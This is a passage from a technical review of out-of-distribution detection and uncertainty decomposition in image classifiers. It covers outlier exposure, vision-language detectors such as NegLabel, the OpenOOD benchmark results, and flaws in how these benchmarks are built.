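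Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also each be used for the task meant for the other. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction for language-model agents, describes results in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones.

Defenders reply that the two kinds of uncertainty may really occur together. Ambiguous photographs may be rare in the training data, for example, so a network has fewer examples to learn from where the labels are least clear. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that the proper test is whether a change in one kind of uncertainty leaves the estimate of the other unchanged, since correlation alone is not a failure. Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, but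 they estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measured the true correlation more directly. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. The entropy of these shares is the aleatoric part of a network's expected loss. The rest is the *regret*, the excess over the loss of the best possible predictor. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret. The true entropy and regret had a correlation of 0.87, so estimates of them that are highly correlated on these images could be accurate.

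Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, reached a similar conclusion for regression. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known processes, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance among plausible functions, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average rank correlation of 0.42, and an ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36. They conclude that, under this definition, the problem is less severe than earlier work reported. When they instead defined epistemic uncertainty as expected excess error, most methods' estimates were more strongly correlated than the true values.

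This defence weakens the argument from correlation but does not show that the estimates are good. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true expected excess error ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Paplhám and colleagues looked for datasets on which separate estimates ought to help, and found two where the total expected loss and the regret clearly ranked the images differently. Even on these two datasets, combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using the better estimate alone.

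The formula itself causes part of the problem. Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble give "cat" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The expected entropy is 0.325 / 5 = 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033. All the uncertainty arises because one member differs from the others, but the formula classes two thirds of it as aleatoric. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that, for two classes, no other five predictions with the same total uncertainty have a larger mutual information. They conjecture a similar limit for more classes. The limit applies only when the expected entropy is at most (log 2)/N for N members, so it affects larger ensembles less.

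Confident networks often fall in this range. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their image classifiers from 4 million to 41 million parameters, mutual information's share of the total fell to about 20%. Expected entropy was often better than mutual information at recognising images from three classes held out of training. The formula may explain the smaller share, but another proposal is that a large network already averages over many internal solutions, which makes separately trained copies more alike.

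Others object to the two categories themselves. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers want to distinguish more quantities than two categories can cover. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) adds that popular definitions contradict each other. One disagreement is about when epistemic uncertainty should be greatest. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that mutual information is the wrong measure if epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance. When every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.193 nats, about half its value for the two networks that disagree about the large cat.

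*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but defends it for its conceptual basis and its record in choosing data to label and in detecting errors and OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the decision it informs. On CIFAR-10H, they ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret and by how well those estimates detected OOD images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones. It therefore seems safer to test a score on the intended task than to trust it because it is called epistemic.

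### When all the members are wrong

Disagreement measures how much uncertainty about the label remains, among the networks considered, given the training data and the prior. Li and colleagues found that it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though an unfamiliar input does not become more familiar. It also depends on which networks the method includes. The members of a typical ensemble all have the same architecture and training data, so they may make the same mistakes.

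Wizgall and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a formula. For squared error, the expected excess error of a prediction is

variance among the plausible functions + (their mean − the prediction)²

Suppose that, given the data and a suitable prior, a quantity has a mean of about 10 and a variance of 1, but five networks are too simple to fit the data and all predict about 6. The expected excess error is the variance plus the squared difference between 10 and 6, or 1 + 16 = 17. If the variance among the five networks is 0.01, an engineer who looks only at their disagreement will see almost no uncertainty. In the benchmark, every method's epistemic estimates followed the first term of this sum more closely than the sum itself.

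A test with wines illustrates how much the choice of networks matters. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wines, then used the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect red wines. They chose red and white test wines that were equally far from the training data overall but differed in how their measurements combined. An ensemble did best, with an AUROC of only 0.67. The two methods with the most accurate uncertainty estimates in the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55 because their estimates hardly changed for the red wines. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.95, so the measurements did contain the information needed to tell them apart.

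Under additional assumptions, agreement across many inputs can help estimate a model's accuracy, but agreement on one input does not show that the answer is right. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes mixed in. Ensembles did best, yet fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct. For the average of ten members to reach 90%, at least nine must give the same class a probability of one half or more, so the members largely agreed even on the wrong answers in this group.

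## What changes when a detector is shown or told about unfamiliar things?

An engineer can rely less on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs by including examples of them in a detector's training. If the detector uses a model that relates images to text, a list of names of unfamiliar things can serve a similar purpose.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on labelled examples together with an auxiliary collection of outliers, which need no labels. Their method minimises

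average of −log p_y(x) over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers

Here y is the correct class of x, x′ is an outlier and K is the number of classes. The first part is the usual classification loss. The second part is smallest when softmax gives every class the same probability, 1/K. With three classes, an outlier with the logits (4, 1, 0) adds a penalty of 2.40. An outlier with equal logits adds the minimum, 1.10. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy barely changed, but Li and colleagues later measured a drop in accuracy.

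For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images. Across several other sets of unfamiliar images, exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.73 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100. Exposure also helped with images quite unlike the outliers, as when a house-number classifier's AUROC for detecting emojis and similar icons rose from 0.964 to 0.998 after exposure to these natural images.

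Outlier exposure also partly corrected generative models' tendency to assign high density to images of house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN model of CIFAR-10, adding a penalty whenever an outlier's log-likelihood was not well below a training image's. The model's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.76.

The choice of outliers strongly affects how much detection improves. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 network hardly helped. For a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved as the number of outlier classes from CIFAR-100 rose from 10 to 30, but barely beyond that. Variety seemed to matter more than quantity, since 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures worked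 almost as well as a larger sample.

Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results. They kept the outlier classes separate from the test classes, because any overlap turns the test into ordinary supervised classification. An earlier version of their benchmark had allowed such overlap. Exposure to outliers from 597 ImageNet classes raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 on near OOD images, but only from 0.78 to 0.81 on far ones. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on near images and fell from 0.90 to 0.89 on far ones. They conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test images resemble the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used more varied pictures from the web, which may explain why exposure helped on a wider range of test images in their work.

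### An extra class and invented outliers

A more direct approach is to add a class for "none of these" and train the network to assign outliers to it. The cat-dog network then has a third output and no longer has to divide all the probability between cats and dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than training the network towards uniform predictions on outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained both kinds of network in the same way and found only small differences.

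Collecting outliers takes work, and someone has to remove any that belong to a known class. *VOS* (2022) generates them instead. The method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, and draws artificial feature vectors from low-density regions. The network then learns to separate these vectors from real ones. For networks that locate objects in images, this lowered FPR95 by up to 9.36% compared with the best earlier method, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025).

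The gains were much smaller for image classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, VOS had an AUROC of 0.877 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.876 for the energy score on an ordinary network and 0.948 for outlier exposure. NPOS, a version that replaces the Gaussians with nearest neighbours, reached 0.898. An invented feature vector doesn't come from an image, so training on it cannot make the earlier layers respond to a property they currently discard, such as the colour of a green dog.

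### What the outliers teach

The simplest way to use outliers is to train a binary classifier to separate them from the training inputs. Suppose a share π of the examples are outliers, and let q be the classifier's probability that x is familiar. At a given x, where the two groups have densities p_in(x) and p_out(x), the expected loss is proportional to

−(1 − π) · p_in(x) · log q − π · p_out(x) · log(1 − q)

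To find the best q, set the derivative to zero, which gives (1 − π) · p_in(x) / q = π · p_out(x) / (1 − q). Solving for q gives

q(x) = (1 − π) · p_in(x) / ((1 − π) · p_in(x) + π · p_out(x))

This is one minus P(OOD | x) from Bayes' rule, except that p_out and π now describe the outliers the engineer supplied. The odds are

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = ((1 − π) / π) · p_in(x) / p_out(x)

A perfect binary classifier therefore ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities. Changing π multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it does not affect the AUROC.

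Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds perfectly, several other methods also rank inputs by the ratio p_in/p_out. One adds an extra class for outliers and uses one minus its probability as the score. Another fine-tunes a network so that its energy score is high on training inputs and low on outliers. A plain density model gives the same ranking when the outliers are uniform noise, because p_out is then constant and the ranking depends only on p_in. A density model of photographs therefore has the same goal as a classifier that separates photographs from static, and there is little reason to expect such a classifier to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar.

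Outlier exposure estimates something slightly different. Pushing an outlier's prediction towards uniform has the same average effect as giving it a random label. The best prediction is therefore a mixture of the correct class probabilities, with weight q, and a uniform distribution, with weight 1 − q. If m is the largest class probability for x on the assumption that x is familiar, the maximum softmax probability becomes

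q · m + (1 − q) / K

Suppose the curled-up animal has q = 0.98 and m = 0.5, while an airplane that looks more like a dog than a cat has q = 0.02 and m = 1.

| Score | Curled-up animal | Airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class: one minus its probability (q) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Extra class: largest probability of a known class (q · m) | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Outlier exposure gives the airplane the higher score, even though the network has learned that the airplane is almost certainly an outlier. The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows, and with a thousand classes the airplane would score 0.02.

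These results describe ideal training, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, using outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. The binary detector shared its inner layers with the classifier, which worked better than training the two separately. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | OpenImages (the outliers) | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
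|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, no outliers | 63.7 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 |
| Binary detector | 0.04 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Extra class, q | 0.05 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| Extra class, q · m | 1.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 55.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 54.1 |

The binary detector was almost perfect on new OpenImages pictures but did worse than ordinary softmax on CIFAR-100, probably because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, so a CIFAR-100 picture looks more like the training data than an OpenImages photograph does. The scores that also include label uncertainty did better on CIFAR-100, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend q · m as the safest choice when the engineer does not know what to expect.

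A detector trained with outliers measures whether an input resembles the training data more than it resembles those outliers. Suppose dogs on snow make up 0.1% of the training photographs and 0.01% of the outliers. A perfect binary classifier trained on equal numbers of training photographs and outliers gives a picture of a dog on snow a 0.91 probability of being familiar. If the engineer instead uses winter scenes as outliers, and 0.9% of them show dogs on snow, the probability for the same picture falls to 0.10, even though the training photographs are unchanged.

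### Comparing an image with names

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors. Its developers trained the two on 400 million captioned images so that each image and its caption have similar vectors. An engineer can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "this is a photo of a cat" and picking the closest, which requires no training images of cats.

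Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector called MCM. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of known class i, the score is

max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

This score is the maximum softmax probability, computed from similarities instead of logits. Ming and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1, which has the same effect as ODIN's high temperature because the similarities differ by only a few tenths. On ImageNet, using the largest similarity without softmax raised the average FPR95 from 43% to 69%.

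MCM uses only the names of known classes, so a picture of an airplane can still fit "dog" a little better than "cat". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added names of other things. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 whose vectors are farthest from the known names. The score is the known names' share of the total:

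Σ_known exp(s_i / τ) / (Σ_known exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j / τ))

with τ = 0.01. In practice, NegLabel divides the negative names into 100 groups and averages the scores, which limits the effect of chance matches. The following invented similarities, with only two negative names, show how the two scores differ.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Airplane (negative) | Teapot (negative) | MCM | NegLabel |
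|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.520 | 1.00 |
| Curled-up animal | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Airplane | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.505 | 0.00 |

MCM gives the curled-up animal the lowest score because its score falls both when the label is uncertain and when the class is new. NegLabel adds up the scores for all the known names, so confusion between cat and dog does not lower the picture's score. This also helps under covariate shift. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, MCM's average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.82, while NegLabel's stayed at 0.94.

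*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the NegLabel score as the model's confidence that an image belongs to the known set. That confidence depends on the competing names, just as the density ratio depends on the outliers. Choosing 10,000 names at random from WordNet lowered the average AUROC from 0.94 to 0.92. Using titles of English Wikipedia articles lowered it to 0.88, and on photographs of textures it fell from 0.90 to 0.73, perhaps because few titles describe surfaces. Adding more names does not always help. The AUROC was 0.92 with 1,000 WordNet names and 0.93 with 50,000, still below 0.94, because the later additions are closer to the known classes.

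### Newer ways to choose the names

*OODD* (2025) adds a dictionary that the detector updates during testing. The table shows results for CLIP with ImageNet as the known data, averaged over four sets of outside images, including one of plants and one of textures.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95, plants | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.908 | 42.7% | 30.9% | 57.8% |
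| MCM with OODD | 0.937 | 24.8% | 2.2% | 30.7% |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 25.4% | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| NegLabel with OODD | 0.960 | 18.8% | 0.9% | 30.7% |

Detectors that adapt the negative names to the images they receive have since reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on the same four sets. On the near OOD images of OpenOOD v1.5, however, the best of them reaches 0.82, compared with 0.77 for NegLabel and 0.81 for SCALE with an ordinary ResNet-50. Negative names therefore bring little advantage over SCALE on the hardest images, although these detectors, unlike SCALE, don't need a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

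An engineer can ask a language model for suitable negative names instead of searching a dictionary. *NegAS* (2026) does this for object detection and then compares each suggestion with every known label. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the vector of a guessed name may lie among those of the known classes, so that familiar images match it too. For example, "husky" would be a poor negative name if the known classes are dogs and wolves.

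Liu and colleagues instead use the language model to list the parts of known objects, such as the body and handle of a basket. One score measures whether each part looks right, which can help detect a bucket shaped like a basket. A second measures whether the parts fit together properly, which can help detect a cup whose handle is in the wrong place for a basket. They report that this reduced the false positive rate by about 55% on a benchmark of similar bird species. The method doesn't require guessing which unfamiliar objects might appear, but the known classes must have recognisable parts.

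### Unknown to whom?

CLIP's 400 million captioned images probably included plants, textures and most of the other things in these tests. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls such inputs "PT-OOD", for "pre-trained", and examines whether networks can still flag them. Zhang and colleagues normally train classifiers only on in-distribution images but had to make an exception for CLIP. If overlap between the outliers and the test classes makes a test of outlier exposure too easy, the same objection seems to apply to tests of CLIP.

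Ming and colleagues reply that OOD should mean outside the task's classes, not outside the pretraining data. Someone who runs a cat-dog classifier wants it to reject airplanes, and pretraining on airplanes helps it do so. This is a good answer for users who can list the classes they care about and expect the other inputs to be everyday objects. For them, the tests measure the right ability, which is recognising that an input is not on the list.

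The reply does not help a hospital that wants to catch a disease nobody had described when CLIP's developers collected their data. The training data would contain no images of the disease, and NegLabel's labels would not include its name. To test such cases, researchers would need images of things that first appeared after the pretraining data was collected, or pretraining data they could search for overlap. They can rarely search a language model's training data, because developers seldom disclose it.

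## How well do detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Papers on OOD detection rarely test the same combinations of datasets, which makes published scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues charted the tests in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods under the same conditions.

### Near and far results

The familiar images in OpenOOD's largest test are 45,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used to train the classifier. The near OOD group consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other classes in the larger collection that ImageNet is part of) and NINCO (a smaller set of hand-checked photographs). The far group consists of iNaturalist (plants), Textures (close-ups of patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from the web). The table shows the average AUROC for each group in this test and two smaller ones.

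| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
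| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

No method is best on every dataset. Of these seven, ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it beats the maximum softmax probability by 0.11 on far images and by only 0.02 on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near images has been slower partly because researchers mostly used far ones to develop their methods. Changing how the classifier was trained helped more on near images than changing the detection method. When the classifier was trained with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each photograph, ASH reached 0.82 on near images, the best result in the benchmark at the time.

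When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the familiar images, most methods' AUROC on unfamiliar images resembling those classes fell by more than 0.10. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. A detector with this weakness would often reject a known class shown in unusual conditions, such as a dog in fog.

Newer methods have not raised the averages much. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) introduces VarRatio, a score that needs no tuning and no OOD data. It divides an image's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of its distances to all the classes. Its AUROC averaged 0.89 across 11 networks on the five outside sets in the ImageNet test, while SCALE's results for a single ResNet-50 average about 0.91 on the same sets. VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++, the score it modifies,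 on 16 of 17 networks.

### Known objects among the unfamiliar images

Some of the detectors' apparent errors are correct answers, because the supposedly unfamiliar images contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's thousand classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist. Sometimes an entire category overlaps, as "hayfield" does with the known class "hay". In other cases, the object is incidental, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

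Such images limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose a share c of the outside images really show known objects, and the detector gives them the same range of scores as ordinary familiar images. It ranks each of them below a random familiar image half the time, so the highest possible AUROC is

(1 − c) · 1 + c · ½ = 1 − c/2

For SSB-hard, this is 0.79. Part of the gap between near and far results may therefore come from the labels.

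A benchmark can also penalise better networks when its supposedly unfamiliar images contain known objects. A vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the benchmark counted the picture as correctly rejected. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. On a set of plant, animal and fungus species, it fell by 26 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33 for the Mahalanobis score, so those images had also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

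NINCO is a replacement test set of 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. The best detector tested on it, which applies the Mahalanobis score to a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the known sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which resemble bagels. Other combinations of score and network failed on much easier images. With the ConvNeXt network, both the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted every plain black, white or grey image, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

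### A new look or a new class?

Detectors also reject known objects that look different from the training photographs. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues had an FPR95 of 11% on Textures, meaning that it accepted 11% of those images at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. About a quarter of the Textures images show known objects. If the detector had accepted 95% of these, it would have accepted about 24% of the dataset from them alone. It must therefore have rejected more than half of the images of known objects, probably because close-ups of patterns look unlike typical ImageNet photographs.

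In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test that changes the class while keeping the style of the photographs similar. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger ImageNet collection. They left out broader and narrower versions of the known classes, and classes that people cannot tell apart from known ones, such as violas, which look like violins. They also left out all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways.

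The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, sketches of known classes count as familiar and the photographs in ImageNet-OOD as unfamiliar.

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
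| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH scores 0.055 higher than the maximum softmax probability on OpenImage-O but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors in the study improved on softmax by more than 0.009. Every score in the last column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. The maximum softmax probability made this mistake least often.

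A small change to a picture can greatly change a detector's ranking of it. A network labelled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and three other detectors each ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct ranked it as more familiar than only about 61% of those images.

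The researchers also applied the detectors to networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. As expected, they could not tell ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet, but they tended to flag heavily blurred pictures as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones. A detector's success on a benchmark may therefore come partly from simple differences in image quality.

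### Recognising the dataset instead of novelty

For some detectors, researchers fit a constant, a set of weights or a small network to example OOD images. They usually test the detector on other images from the same outside dataset. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but the detector may have learned only to recognise that dataset. For example, if the OOD images used for fitting are photographs of plants, a detector that flags anything green and leafy would do well on other photographs of plants but miss an unfamiliar tool.

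Lee and Kang measured this effect by testing each fitted detector on the same images under two conditions. In the first, they fitted it to one half of an outside dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it to all the other outside datasets, so the tested dataset was new to it. They repeated this for every outside dataset, using 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The table shows the average AUROCs.

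| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Weighting all the features gives an AUROC of 0.989 on ImageNet, but about three quarters of the gain over VarRatio disappears on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the same method does worse on new datasets than no fitting. A single constant chosen on the validation images that OpenOOD sets aside did not have this problem, as its AUROC was practically the same either way. This supports Zhang and colleagues' practice of tuning on separate outside data, at least for one constant.

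To find out what the detectors were using, Lee and Kang fitted them to each image's distances from all the known classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class each one belongs to. On a new dataset, AUROC dropped by 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting for ImageNet, and by 0.168 and 0.068 for CIFAR-100. The detectors had apparently learned which known classes each outside dataset resembled. For example, photographs of wild plants might all lie close to the class "daisy".

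For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss on a new dataset:

loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the shift from the average features of familiar images to those of the tested dataset, scaled to account for how much the features vary, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other outside datasets. If Δ has length 2, the loss is 0.2 when cos θ is 0.9 and 1.2 when it is 0.4. Lee and Kang measured average cosines close to 0.9 for inputs without class identity and close to 0.4 for inputs with it. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. The formula is exact for linear detectors and applies to others only by analogy.

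### Dogs among cats

Li and colleagues argue that cleaner tests and better scores cannot fix the main problem, which is that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. For example, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

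Li and colleagues tested how much overlap between the features of familiar and outside images limits detection on ImageNet. They used an *oracle*, a linear classifier trained on the features of both groups and tested on new images from the same groups. Ordinary detectors don't have this information, so Li and colleagues treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as error that no feature-based method can avoid. If the oracle reached 0.93 and the Mahalanobis score 0.75, the Mahalanobis score's error would be 0.25, with 0.07 due to the overlap and 0.18 to how the detector uses the features. For four ImageNet networks, even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder outside images from familiar ones.

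A linear oracle probably overstates what detectors can achieve in practice, although one with a curved boundary could do better. Lee and Kang's weights for all the features are also a linear classifier fitted to outside images, and their AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917 on a new dataset. At least some of the gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle may therefore arise because the oracle is fitted to one particular dataset.

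Li and colleagues found something similar when they improved the Mahalanobis score by removing irrelevant directions. They used familiar and outside images together to find the main directions of variation, and kept the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. An engineer would therefore need to know what kinds of outside images to expect before choosing which directions to keep.

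### Several right labels, or none

Scores based on logits fail in a different way, because they respond to label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. Networks' predictions were much less certain for them than for other ImageNet photographs, and the logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

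Networks can also be confident about images unlike their training data, which is why these scores have an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 networks. In a smaller experiment, a network was trained to tell cars from trucks and then shown dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so a confidence threshold could not have separated the two.

Two of their other examples are less convincing. None of the logit scores did much better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many of these pictures show zebras, a known class, so accepting those pictures was correct. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs derived from image captions, and FPR95 was at least 95%. But these pairs have the same three possible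 labels as the training data, so a user might want the model to accept them.

### Attempts at a remedy

Li and colleagues went on to test the most common remedies:

- **Combined scores.** Adding the Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability helped some networks detect Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

- **Outlier exposure.** For a CIFAR-10 network, training on outliers improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of the known classes from other collections or with added corruption. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

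- **An extra class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

- **Epistemic uncertainty.** They fitted a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added training data, its detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network, because the disagreement shrank. They argue that ensembles have the same limitation.

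- **Scale.** Larger networks learned more of the features that distinguish ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, but only slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, which learned from a huge collection of web images, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. The best of six ordinary scores was well below the oracle.

The loss of accuracy from outlier exposure is the most serious result for a system that must work in fog or in another hospital. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point, so an engineer who checked only those images could easily miss the problem.

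### When a worse density model detects better

Li and colleagues also explain why a better generative model may not be a better detector. By Bayes' rule, the best score is the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), but a generative model supplies only p_in(x).

In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and outside values follow N(2,1). The ratio is

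p_out(x) / p_in(x) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio of the outside density to the familiar density rises with x, so the best detector rejects the largest values. A detector that uses the exact familiar density instead rejects the values farthest from 0 in either direction. The familiar density is 0.054 at x = −2 and 0.242 at x = 1, so this detector rejects −2 first. Yet −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the outside one, while 1 is equally likely under both. The AUROC is 0.86 for the exact density and 0.92 for the ratio.

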